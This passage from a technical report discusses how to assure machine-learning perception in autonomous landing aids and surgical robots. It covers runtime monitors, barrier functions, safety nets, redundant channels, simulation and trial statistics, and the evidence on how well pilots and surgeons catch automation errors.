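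Go-arounds carry their own risks, and airliners normally make only a few per thousand approaches. Even the most lenient setting in the table would add ten per thousand. ASTM advises designers to choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate but leaves the number to the system's specification.

Checking every frame makes the problem worse. With a 1% false-alarm rate and 820 independent frames, almost every good approach would trigger at least one alarm. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about 1 approach in 1,000, but would add a delay of 0.2 seconds after the first alarm. If one patch of glare affects many successive frames, the false alarms will cluster and the rule will help much less.

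### Barriers and forbidden zones in surgery

Surgical robots can use a control barrier function, a formula that limits how quickly the robot may approach a boundary. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC*, used one to keep surgical instruments inside the camera's view. If s is the instrument's position in the image, c the centre of the safe area and r its radius, the remaining margin is

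$$h(s)=r^2-\lVert s-c\rVert^2$$

The controller may choose only movements for which

$$h(s_{\text{next}})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s_{\text{now}})$$

With an α of 0.5, the value used in the experiments, h can fall by at most half in each step. If r is 100 pixels and the instrument is 80 pixels from the centre, its next position can be at most about 91 pixels from the centre. The controller shrinks the radius to allow for uncertainty. If it subtracts 10 pixels, the limit falls to about 85.

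In simulation, the instrument stayed in view 61.7% of the time without the barrier, 99.0% with it, and 99.98% when the controller also learned from past movement errors and adjusted the margin. In a test on a commercial surgical robot, the full system kept the target point in view 99.92% of the time. The test used a cloth model with three sewn-on spheres to represent lymph nodes.

This system accounts for uncertainty in how the robot moves and where a point will appear in the image, but not for the possibility that the point belongs to the wrong tissue.

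A forbidden zone tied to anatomy works similarly, with the boundary drawn around something the robot must not touch. A bone-milling robot can take its boundary from a preoperative scan, because bone keeps its shape. The bile ducts move as the surgeon pulls on the gallbladder, so a robot used in gallbladder surgery has to keep locating them during the operation.

If a perception model draws the protected zone, its errors can defeat the protection. For example, if the model swapped the labels of the cystic duct and the common bile duct, the robot would protect the cystic duct and clip the common bile duct without crossing its barrier.

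A useful zone needs separate evidence of which duct is which. One option is a dye that makes bile ducts glow under near-infrared light and may show where they join. Software could also check whether the proposed duct leads into the gallbladder, a rough equivalent of the geometric check on a runway. Both methods would still work less well when fat or inflamed tissue hides the junction.

### Safety nets: correcting every known error

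A backup can be perfect if engineers know in advance every input the network gets wrong. A safety net applies this idea by pairing the network with a lookup table of corrections. The computer checks the table first and uses the network's answer only if the input is not listed.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built safety nets for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. Both systems already had tables giving the correct advice for every point on a grid of distances, angles, speeds or times. The full table for a real system of this kind needs at least 4 GiB of memory, and a current flight computer has 512 MB, so the researchers trained small networks to reproduce the advice.

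| System | Grid points | Correct without the table | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| Climb and descent advice | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 223 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues tested the networks on every grid point and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong, about 7,500 points in the first system and 810,000 in the second. The combined systems therefore give the right advice at every grid point. They argue that this meets EASA's objective for generalisation bounds, since the gap between tested and actual performance on the grid is zero.

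The computer rounds to the nearest grid point, so the guarantee between points depends on how fine the grid is. A production system would also need grids with roughly 30 to 20,000 times as many points in each part.

The method suits functions with only a few inputs and a known correct answer for each combination. A conventional algorithm can supply the correct answers for Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude adviser, so the adviser might qualify if engineers could put its inputs on a reasonably small grid. Networks that find runways or bile ducts don't qualify, because the number of possible input images is far too large.

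### How independent are two channels?

The other common protection is a second channel that does the same job. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both. The combined rate becomes

$$P\approx\beta\times10^{-5}+\left[(1-\beta)\times10^{-5}\right]^2$$

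| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.01% | About 1 in 900 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | About 1 in a million |

If 1% of channel failures are shared, the system fails about a thousand times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. To meet the one-in-a-billion limit, the share has to be slightly below 0.01%. As Butler and Finelli warned, testing cannot practically show this. Showing it with 95% confidence would require about 30,000 channel failures with none shared, which would take about 3 billion hours of operation. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence mainly from the design.

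That argument is weak for two networks trained on the same images. Different starting weights or architectures may lead to different small errors, but both networks learn from the same wrong labels, and neither sees the rare conditions missing from the images. Networks built by two teams with separate data would do better, although both would probably perform worse in low sun.

Shared difficulty matters even if the networks have nothing else in common. Suppose 1% of approaches have low sun, each network fails on 10% of those, and neither fails otherwise. Each network fails on 1 approach in 1,000, so independence would suggest a joint failure on one in a million. The actual rate is

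$$0.01\times0.1\times0.1=10^{-4}$$

or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. This happens even though the networks fail independently of each other within the low-sun approaches.

A camera and a radar make a better pair because different conditions affect them. Glare does not affect radar, and fog affects it much less than it affects a camera. If the conditions that degrade each sensor never overlapped, the two could fail together less often than a calculation assuming independent failures predicts. However, heavy rain can degrade both, and radar may not show the runway's edges precisely enough to replace the camera near the ground.

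The two sensors may also share a power supply, a computer or a runway database. If the database gives the wrong coordinates for a runway corner, or the crew selects the wrong parallel runway, both channels could agree on the same wrong position. A designer who claims credit for two channels has to trace each shared dependency and either remove it or show that its failure is rare enough.

In surgery, an ordinary camera and a near-infrared camera respond to different properties of the tissue, but they often share an endoscope, so blood on the lens could obscure both images.

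## Simulation, flight tests and tissue experiments

A perception model, its monitor and its controller can each pass their own tests and still fail together. A test on still images scores each output separately, but in a working aircraft or robot, each output affects how the machine moves and therefore changes the next image. Engineers call this a closed loop, and they test it in simulators, in flight and on tissue.

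### What a still-image test leaves out

Suppose an aircraft is y metres to the right of the runway's centreline. The network estimates the offset as y + e, where e is its error, and the autopilot removes a tenth of that estimate before the next frame:

$$y_{\text{next}}=y-0.1\,(y+e)$$

If e is random and independent from frame to frame, with a standard deviation of 10 m, the errors mostly cancel and the aircraft strays by only about 2.3 m. If e is 10 m in every frame, the aircraft settles 10 m to the left. Testing on still images would show a typical error of 10 m in both cases.

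The loop can also amplify an error. If the network reports an aircraft 10 m to the right of the centreline as 2 m to the left, and gets other offsets wrong in the same proportion, the autopilot steers further right. Suppose the offset then grows by 2% per frame. At ten frames a second, it almost triples in five seconds. A still-image test could easily miss this, because most images from well-flown approaches are taken near the centreline, where the errors are small.

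The project that took a learned appendectomy policy into live rabbits measured how misleading such a test can be. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* compares 31 designs. The researchers measured how closely each one predicted a surgeon's recorded movements, then let it operate in a simulator for 16 episodes of 15 seconds. They counted a violation if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from its entry port. The designs below differ only in how many blocks of the vision network the researchers retrained:

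| Blocks retrained | Prediction error | Episodes with a violation | Full approach without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

The design that predicted the surgeon best was the most dangerous in use. A timing fault had a similar effect. The sensors recorded an instrument's depth about a third of a second later than its angle. Leaving this delay uncorrected reduced the prediction error from 0.148 to 0.138, presumably because the test recordings contained the same delay. But the share of episodes in which the robot safely lifted the appendix fell from 81% to 19%.

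### Flight tests

Some airliners can already land without pilot input, but only on suitably equipped runways (*How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, from Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre). Airbus's ATTOL project (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing) instead used cameras and image recognition on an A350-1000 with test pilots aboard. When the project ended in June 2020, Airbus reported more than 500 flights. About 450 of them only gathered video for developing the algorithms, and six, each with five take-offs and landings, tested the automation itself.

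The FAA took part in a smaller campaign with the company Daedalean in Florida in March 2021. According to AVweb (2022), FAA staff flew aboard an aircraft supplied by the avionics maker Avidyne, and the agency published a 140-page report the following year. Daedalean says one aim was to see whether the W-shaped learning assurance process could satisfy the FAA.

Daedalean's video of the tests shows eight landings in one day. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021) reports that some were on runways included in the network's training data and others on runways that were not. The new runways make this a test of generalisation, but a single day in one state covers little of the weather and light in an airline's ODD. Daedalean also intended the system to assist a pilot. When a person steers, the network's errors affect the flight path only if the pilot follows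 them, so such flights provide less evidence about the closed loop than flights under autopilot would.

More recently, NASA, the US defence research agency DARPA and Sikorsky flew an experimental Black Hawk helicopter that can operate with or without a pilot. *Flight Test Evaluation of Autonomous Descending-Decelerating Precision Point-in-Space Approach to the Ground* (2025) describes automated landings along a published instrument procedure on which the helicopter slows as it descends. These flights provide evidence about guidance and control, but not about how well a network would find the landing site.

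Even if all 30 ATTOL landings went perfectly, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be almost 10% per landing. Showing through flight tests alone that a system meets the limit for a major failure condition would take about 150,000 failure-free landings, or 5,000 times as many as ATTOL made.

The FAA is nevertheless studying more critical uses. Its *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) concerns a learned system at the highest assurance level, which EASA's guidance and the draft industry standard both exclude. The paper uses "Overarching Properties", in which the applicant shows that the requirements capture what people want, that the system meets them, and that anything else it does is harmless. Flight tests can support the claim that the system meets its requirements, but they are much weaker evidence that it has no harmful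 behaviour in conditions the tests did not cover.

### Trials on tissue

Several surgical trials have produced perfect scores, usually with some of the difficulty removed. The main early example is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR). In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) used STAR to stitch together cut ends of bowel inside live pigs, then observed the animals for a week.

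STAR used a near-infrared camera to follow markers on the tissue, so it did not have to recognise the bowel's edges unaided. It planned its stitches during the pauses between breaths, when the bowel was still. A small network correctly detected the start and end of these pauses in about 92% of tests on artificial bowel and 90% of samples from four live pigs. For this component, results on artificial tissue were a good guide to results in live animals.

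An operator chose between suture plans and adjusted the robot by hand when it missed a stitch. Saeidi and colleagues report that more than 83% of the suturing was autonomous. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in live animals STAR placed only 66% of stitches correctly at the first attempt, so about one stitch in three needed correction.

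SRT-H works without markers, but its eight successful operations were on excised pig gallbladders, which did not bleed or move with breathing. Kim and colleagues also tested it with red dye in place of blood, and it still performed well, although nothing in its training data looked like this.

The robot made many mistakes in these trials and corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that its upper network chose the right next step 97% of the time. If every wrong choice had been final, the robot would have had at most a 60% chance of completing all 17 steps, and less than a 2% chance of completing eight perfect operations in a row. The loop evidently repaired most of the errors, which a test on separate images could not have shown.

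Eye surgery leaves less room for correction. In January 2026, Bian, Deng and Li published results for ARISE, a robot that injects drugs under the retina or into its veins. It succeeded in all 60 injections in excised pig eyes and all 48 in the eyes of live animals. Its positioning errors were 80% smaller than those of people working by hand and 55% smaller than those of people controlling a robot. However, an injection is much shorter than an operation.

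Zhang, Gehlbach and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning–based autonomous retinal vein cannulation in ex vivo porcine eyes*, reported that another eye robot succeeded in 90% of 20 still eyes and 83% of six eyes that moved as if the patient were breathing. A person did the easier steps and supervised. With only six moving eyes, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

### Removing a tumour the camera cannot see

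In kidney surgery, the surgeon has to cut around a tumour that is partly hidden inside the kidney, leaving a margin of healthy tissue on it. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, trained a separate network for each patient's kidney to infer the tumour's position from the visible surface, using simulated operations based on that patient's CT scan. The robot imaged the kidney again after each cut, because cutting and pulling had changed its shape.

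The robot operated on eight gel kidneys cast from the scans of four patients, and removed every tumour with a clear margin. When the researchers let it look only once, at the start, it failed in all four attempts. It cut into the tumour in three of them, and the supervisor stopped the fourth because the cutting tool came too close to the gripper. The single-look version assumed that the tumour moved rigidly with the vacuum gripper holding it, but the tissue stretched.

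Human help also contributed a great deal to the perfect score. A supervisor had to approve each cutting plan and asked for a new one 20 times across 77 completed cuts. These requests were made when the inferred anatomy looked clearly wrong, usually because the software had outlined the kidney badly. Someone also had to reattach the gripper by hand three times. Six of the eight operations needed a new plan or a reattached gripper, so the results do not show how often the robot would have succeeded alone.

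The gel did not bleed, and the kidney was fully exposed, as in open surgery. In a small side test with instruments and fake blood in view, the instruments disturbed the tumour estimate more than the blood did. A human surgeon also completely removed all four tumours in the same test, taking under four minutes each, compared with 12 for the robot. The surgeon removed less than half as much healthy tissue, but the surgeon's thinnest margins averaged 0.6 mm, compared with 2.2 mm for the robot.

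### Live animals and small numbers

The rabbit appendectomies involved both live tissue and an electrosurgical cutter. The robot completed three of the four, with 66 seconds of autonomous control in total. The surgeon told the robot which phase of the operation it was in, because its phase-recognition network agreed with the surgeon only 25% of the time. In the fourth rabbit, a joint-limit safeguard stopped the arm before the learned policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. The researchers attribute the stop to the controller, but a certification authority would still count it because the authority approves the whole product.

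A December 2025 trial came closer to a full operation. Quast's *No Hands on Deck* reports that MicroPort MedBot's Toumai robot removed a live pig's gallbladder without human intervention, completing 88% of the steps at the first attempt and correcting itself on the rest. Because the trial involved only one animal, it shows that the operation is possible but very little about how often it would go wrong.

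The same arithmetic that applied to flight tests gives these upper limits, treating each operation or injection as an independent trial:

| Trial | Successes | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| SRT-H, excised gallbladders | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| Kidney tumours in gel, with supervisor | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| ARISE, live animal eyes | 48 of 48 | 6% |
| Retinal veins, still excised eyes | 18 of 20 | 28% |
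| Retinal veins, moving excised eyes | 5 of 6 | 58% |
| Appendectomy, live rabbits | 3 of 4 | 75% |

The ARISE limit would be higher if several injections shared an eye and their errors were linked.

These limits can be compared with the failure rates of current surgery. Kilmer and colleagues cite a rate of 5.5% for operations that leave tumour at the edge of the removed tissue. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's rate is no higher would take 53 operations in a row without this failure. A trial of that size is realistic, but the operations would have to be on patients or something convincingly similar. Serious injuries are rarer in gallbladder removal, so the same test would take about 1,000 operations without one.

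A small trial can still expose a common fault quickly. In 15 sessions on a rabbit cadaver, the appendectomy robot's phase recogniser typically jumped to the final phase within 11 seconds. The fault was clear without statistical analysis, so the researchers decided that the surgeon should set the phase in live animals.

### How a simulator earns credit

Since nobody can fly 150,000 test landings, makers of conventional automatic landing systems already rely heavily on simulation. The rules allow an average chance of about one in a million that the aircraft will touch down less than 60 m past the runway threshold. The maker simulates many landings with varying wind, weight and radio-beam errors, then uses far fewer real landings to check the simulator.

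Suppose the simulated touchdown points follow a bell curve, with an average of 400 m past the threshold and a standard deviation of 70 m. The 60 m limit is then

$$\frac{400-60}{70}=4.86$$

standard deviations from the average, and the chance of landing short of it is about 0.6 in a million. A hundred real landings could confirm the average and the spread reasonably well. They could not rule out a true standard deviation of 80 m, which would raise the chance to 11 in a million. The estimate is therefore sensitive even when the bell curve is right.

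The argument is weaker still for a vision network, because its worst errors may not follow the same distribution as its ordinary ones. A network that usually misplaces the runway by a few metres may occasionally mistake a taxiway for the runway. Measuring the few-metre errors would not predict how often that happens, and a simulator would reproduce the mistake only if its images contained whatever misled the network.

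Engineers can at least measure the difference between simulation and reality. For one of the four kidneys, Kilmer and colleagues found an average error in the tumour's position of 0.9 mm on simulated cases and 2.1 mm on real gel. CT scans showed that this was partly because the vacuum gripper had sucked some of the tumour into its cup, which the simulator did not model. A developer could add this effect to the simulator, or widen the safety margin by 1.2 mm, but would then need new gel kidneys to check the improved simulator fairly.

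The image processing can matter more than the simulated physics. The kidney robot's software trims a few pixels from the edge of the kidney's outline, where the depth camera is unreliable. Without the trimming, the average error on the real images rose from 2.1 mm to 13.2 mm, an increase that would not appear in a simulator with perfectly clean edges.

The rabbit project checked its simulator less thoroughly. The chosen design broke the entry-port limit in 19% of simulated episodes but in none of the 15 real sessions on a cadaver, so the simulator may have overestimated how often this happens. The simulator's main purpose was to rank 31 designs, but the researchers ran only the chosen one on the real robot, so they could not test whether the ranking was correct.

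A simulator can also be good enough for training but not for certification. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) announced a live-animal test in which policies trained in simulation performed the surgical tasks of pulling tissue aside, picking up gauze and clipping. Their success shows that the simulated skills transferred, but it is little evidence of how often they would fail, since that depends on rare situations the simulator may not contain. Wachs (2026), in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, notes that surgical simulators are often only as good as their data, and reports that the field lacks standard evaluation methods.

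### Searching for rare failures

Even with a perfect simulator, most of the computing time would go to uneventful landings. Suppose glare varies from one landing to the next along a bell curve, and a landing fails only when glare is more than 4.5 standard deviations above average, which happens 3.4 times in a million. Estimating that failure rate to within about 10% would take roughly 100 failures, which means simulating about 29 million landings.

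Adaptive sampling gets there much faster by steering the simulator towards trouble:

1. Simulate 1,000 landings with ordinary glare and keep the 100 that came closest to failing. Their average glare is about 1.8 standard deviations above normal.
2. Simulate 1,000 more with glare centred on 1.8, and again keep the worst 100. Their average is about 3.5.
3. Simulate 1,000 centred on 3.5. About one in six now fails, which shows that the boundary is near 4.5.
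4. Simulate 500 centred on 4.5, of which about half fail, and correct for having made the glare so strong.

The correction gives each failure a weight, equal to how likely that glare x is in service divided by how likely it was in the search:

$$w(x)=\frac{\varphi(x)}{\varphi(x-4.5)}=e^{\,10.125-4.5x}$$

where φ is the bell curve. A failure right at the boundary counts as about one 25,000th of a failure. Adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 3.4 in a million, with a typical error of 10%. The whole search takes 3,500 simulated landings instead of 29 million.

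The estimated failure rate depends on the distribution of glare assumed in the simulator. If the real standard deviation were 10% larger than the simulator's, failures would be about six times as common, and running more simulations would not reveal the error. Engineers would have to measure extreme glare in the real world, where it is rare.

The search also needs some sign that a landing nearly failed, such as a position error that grows steadily with glare. If a network tracks the correct runway perfectly until it suddenly switches to the parallel one, there is no such sign, and the search could pass close to that failure without finding it. The search could also keep testing glare and never try wet runways. Real failures often result from a sequence of disturbances. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers have applied to the TaxiNet taxiing network, looks for the most probable sequence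 that ends in a failure.

Finding a failure in simulation is useful even when engineers are unsure how likely it is, because they can recreate the conditions with real images and see whether the network makes the same mistake. If it does not, they have found a fault in the simulator.

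## Studies of pilots and surgeons as supervisors

In several of the surgical trials, a person caught errors the machine had made. Safety arguments for assistive functions depend on people doing this. If a landing aid only advises the pilot, or a robot waits for approval before it places a clip, the maker can argue that a person will notice a wrong output and correct it. An authority that accepts this argument can tolerate a less reliable network, so it needs to know how often people catch such errors.

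The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do, and do it in time. The chance of a successful rescue is

$$P(\text{rescue})=p_{\text{notice}}\times p_{\text{diagnose}}\times p_{\text{decide}}\times p_{\text{act}}$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If all four are 95%, the supervisor rescues only 81% of failures. A pilot can sometimes skip the diagnosis, because going around is safe without knowing why the guidance looks wrong.

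### Time needed and time available

*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly 20 professional pilots in a motion simulator noticed two gradual faults. One was an engine losing power over a minute, and the other was ice that made the aircraft pitch up slowly until it stalled. With the autopilot on, the pilots took an average of 20 seconds to notice the engine failure and 78 seconds to notice the ice.

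An aircraft on a 3° approach at 70 m/s descends 73 m in 20 seconds, and about 7 m more before a go-around stops the descent. If a pilot took 20 seconds to notice a fault, the aircraft would reach the ground first unless the fault began at least about 1,200 m from the runway threshold, where the aircraft is 80 m up. If the pilot took 78 seconds, the minimum distance would be about 5,300 m. The comparison is rough, because a sudden jump in the guidance would be easier to spot than a slow drift.

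In the gallbladder recordings used to train SRT-H, placing one clip takes about four seconds. A surgeon watching a robot work at that speed would have about four seconds to complete all four steps. If the robot pauses before every clip and cut, the surgeon has no time limit but still has to identify the duct correctly.

### Pilots and hidden faults

Eight of the 20 pilots on autopilot noticed the effects of the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting for the ice without realising it. Pilots had even more trouble identifying the cause. Only six named ice as plausible, and others suspected a jammed elevator or shifting cargo.

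The test made detection easier in some ways, because the researchers had asked the pilots to call out anything unusual and six of the eight scenarios contained a fault. But the pilots did not normally fly this type of aircraft. A faulty landing aid might also give them less to notice, because an autopilot following a wrong position can move the controls normally.

*Investigation of the Impact of an Undetected Instrument Landing System Failure* (2025) comes closer to that problem. Six pilots flew a simulated approach by hand without being warned that a faulty receiver would show them exactly on course wherever they actually were. The scenario copied the 1990 crash of Alitalia Flight 404, which killed 46 people. Five pilots went around, most of them after they came out of the cloud and saw that the view did not match the instruments. The sixth landed safely.

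This is encouraging, but the pilots depended on the view outside, which fog could hide until too late. With a camera-based aid, the pilot and the camera also view the same scene, so glare could affect both, and both could misidentify a parallel runway as the correct one. The study had only six pilots, five of whom had fewer than 170 hours in aeroplanes. If continuing the approach counts as a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 58%.

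People also follow bad advice when they have more time to think. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose a diversion airport, and the AI recommended one they should have avoided because of traffic. One of eight pilots chose that airport without AI support, compared with three to six of eight with each of three AI designs. Only the largest of these differences is hard to explain by chance.

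### Clinicians and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. Wrong AI advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on the wrong advice.

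A study of 27 radiologists, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a far larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed them ten mammograms with correct advice, to build trust, then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers supplied the advice themselves and presented it as an AI's, so the result measures trust in what was said to be an AI product.

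Such figures need a comparison group, because people also make the same mistakes unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 57% of the consultations where it was wrong. When the researchers hid the AI's suggestion, doctors matched its errors 40% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

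The study most relevant to a surgical camera is by Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*. Twenty-two endoscopists looked for early cancer in videos of the oesophagus, first alone and then with AI. Their published counts give these error rates:

| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 880 | 154 |
| Doctor wrong before seeing the AI's output | 27% | 55% |
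| Doctor wrong after seeing it | 19% | 64% |

Working without the AI, the doctors were twice as likely to be wrong in the cases that the AI got wrong, presumably because those videos were harder. Multiplying the doctors' average error rate by the AI's would therefore underestimate how often both fail, as it would for two networks that both fail in low sun. Seeing the AI's wrong output also made the doctors somewhat less accurate.

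The earlier ISO 14971 risk calculation assumed that surgeons would miss 10% of the robot's errors, which gave one injury in 2,000 operations. If they missed 64%, the rate would be about one in 310, roughly the rate at which human surgeons already cause major bile duct injuries. The 64% figure comes from a different task than identifying a duct, so it is only an illustration, but there is little reason to assume 10%.

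There is little direct evidence from surgery. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* randomly assigned surgeons to watch videos of real injuries with or without AI overlays. In one video, the recognition rate was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlay, but the true effect could plausibly range from 7 points lower to 21 points higher. Among surgeons with a certificate in endoscopic skill, 85% recognised the injury without the overlay and 70% with it. That difference could be due to chance, or the overlay may have distracted them.

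Less experienced surgeons may be poor at checking an AI's identification of anatomy. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, unaided trainees identified the surface of the gallbladder with only 62% accuracy, although they had typically taken part in more than 60 gallbladder operations.

Some researchers think experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting it used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker effects or none. This criticism of the laboratory studies is fair, but a specialist can miss an error even without automation bias, as the first-look errors in the endoscopy study show.

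### Skill after routine use

A supervisor who rarely does the task may gradually become worse at checking it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the best-known evidence, a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish colonoscopy centres. After the centres introduced an AI that highlights polyps, doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

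The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. But the study was observational and did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and the patients in the two periods differed.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in the Polish study may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations. Even a temporary decline would matter for certification, since a pilot or surgeon would also be using the system regularly when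 it failed.

However, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unaided detection among doctors who alternated between rooms with and without AI for three years. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the same doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team points to the small numbers and possible differences between the patients.

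Pilots have a similar problem with manual flying. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that at one large airline, 30% of pilots used the rudder excessively after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Some pilots avoid practising on ordinary flights because they fear triggering the airline's data-monitoring alerts.

### What a surgeon can check in a robot

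*Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho and three co-authors, 2026) reviews how surgeons verify a robot's sensing, planning and motion. Sensing comes first because an error there corrupts the other two. Before a robot drills into a spine, for example, software has to line up the patient's scan with the body on the table. People who judged this alignment from X-ray views could tell large errors from small ones better than chance, but not reliably enough to verify the alignment. An automatic check failed in more than 6% of cases.

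In planning, Cho and colleagues found that most proposals to explain an AI's choices or show its uncertainty were still concepts. Surgeons usually have to transfer an AI's suggestion to the robot themselves, which gives them a chance to reject it. Virtual boundaries on the robot's motion can keep a tool out of dangerous areas, but they depend on the same alignment that surgeons struggle to verify.

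Surgeons may find it harder to check a device when they are not at the controls. In the August 2026 talk on autonomous devices, Agler listed loss of situational awareness as a risk, because users who interact less with a device may lose track of what it and the patient are doing. Agler also listed the opposite of automation bias, in which users reject a device's correct output. Roser and colleagues found that when a doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor stayed wrong in 64% of cases.

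### Displays, alerts and training

Designers reply that these failures are due to poor interfaces as much as to human limits, and some of the evidence supports them. In the icing test, pilots with their hands on the control column felt the autopilot moving it and noticed the problem an average of 23 seconds earlier than the others. Only 2 of those 13 pilots did not notice it until the stall, compared with 6 of the other 7. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more alert ones may have chosen to hold the column. In some newer aircraft, the controls do not move with the autopilot, so pilots don't get this cue.

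Alerts work better for some systems than others. In *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, Perez Gago analysed official investigation reports from 2000 to 2024. Crews responded appropriately more often when they first learned of an electrical or hydraulic failure from an alert message. Alerts helped little with failures of navigation instruments and automatic flight systems, apparently because crews struggled to understand how these complex systems would behave. A vision-based landing aid belongs in this second group. An alert also cannot help if the monitor fails to detect the error.

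A system can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased missed cases. A surgeon might similarly take the lack of a warning as a sign that the duct is safe to cut.

In the endoscopy study, the AI's marking stayed steady in 82% of cases where doctors corrected an error, but in only 38% of those where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Training could teach doctors to distrust a flickering marking. Roser and colleagues recommend simulator practice and reviews of typical AI failures, but did not test whether either helps.

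Shared control has shown more direct benefits. Cho and colleagues describe a system for drilling into the spine that combined a visual overlay, force feedback and tracking of the surgeon's attention. It outperformed both the surgeon alone and the robot alone. Keeping the surgeon's hands involved may therefore work better than asking the surgeon for approval on a screen.

### How much credit the human could earn

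A certifier could express the supervisor's credit as the factor by which supervision reduces risk. That factor is two if people miss half of the dangerous errors and ten if they miss 1 in 10. The results above would support a factor of about two at most. Even for pilots with their hands on the controls, with 2 late detections out of 13, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 41%. The safest assumption is no credit for catching a landing error in the last few seconds or a cut that the robot makes without pausing.

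In aviation, each step up in the severity of a failure condition makes the limit on its probability 100 times stricter. To make up that difference, a pilot supervising the system would have to miss no more than 1 in 100 of its errors. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 299 independent errors without a miss. Showing that the pilot misses no more than 1 in 10, which would make up a tenfold difference, would take 29.

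An experiment would ideally use a different pilot for each fault, because the same pilot is hard to surprise twice. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* describes an experiment in which 18 pilots responded more slowly and less accurately to emergencies they did not expect. It is even harder to make faults as rare as they are in service. If the landing aid were dangerously wrong on 1 approach in 1,000, a pilot would have to fly about 1,000 approaches to encounter one error. Any practical experiment will show faults far more often, so it will probably overestimate how well people detect them in service.

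The faults should be errors that the network actually made, since those tend to be cases that people also find difficult. A comparison group should do the same task without the AI. The researchers should count a rescue only if the pilot starts climbing with enough height left, or the surgeon stops the robot before the blades close. They should also count needless interventions, because a supervisor who rejected everything would never miss an error.

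Studies of gallbladder surgery should include the less experienced surgeons who would use the robot, and should use a separate method, such as dye imaging, to identify each duct. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* calls for prospective human factors studies and reports that no controlled comparison has yet shown that AI reduces bile duct injuries. Researchers should repeat the test after several months of routine use, because surgeons' initial skill at supervising the robot may not last.

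## Records from systems in service

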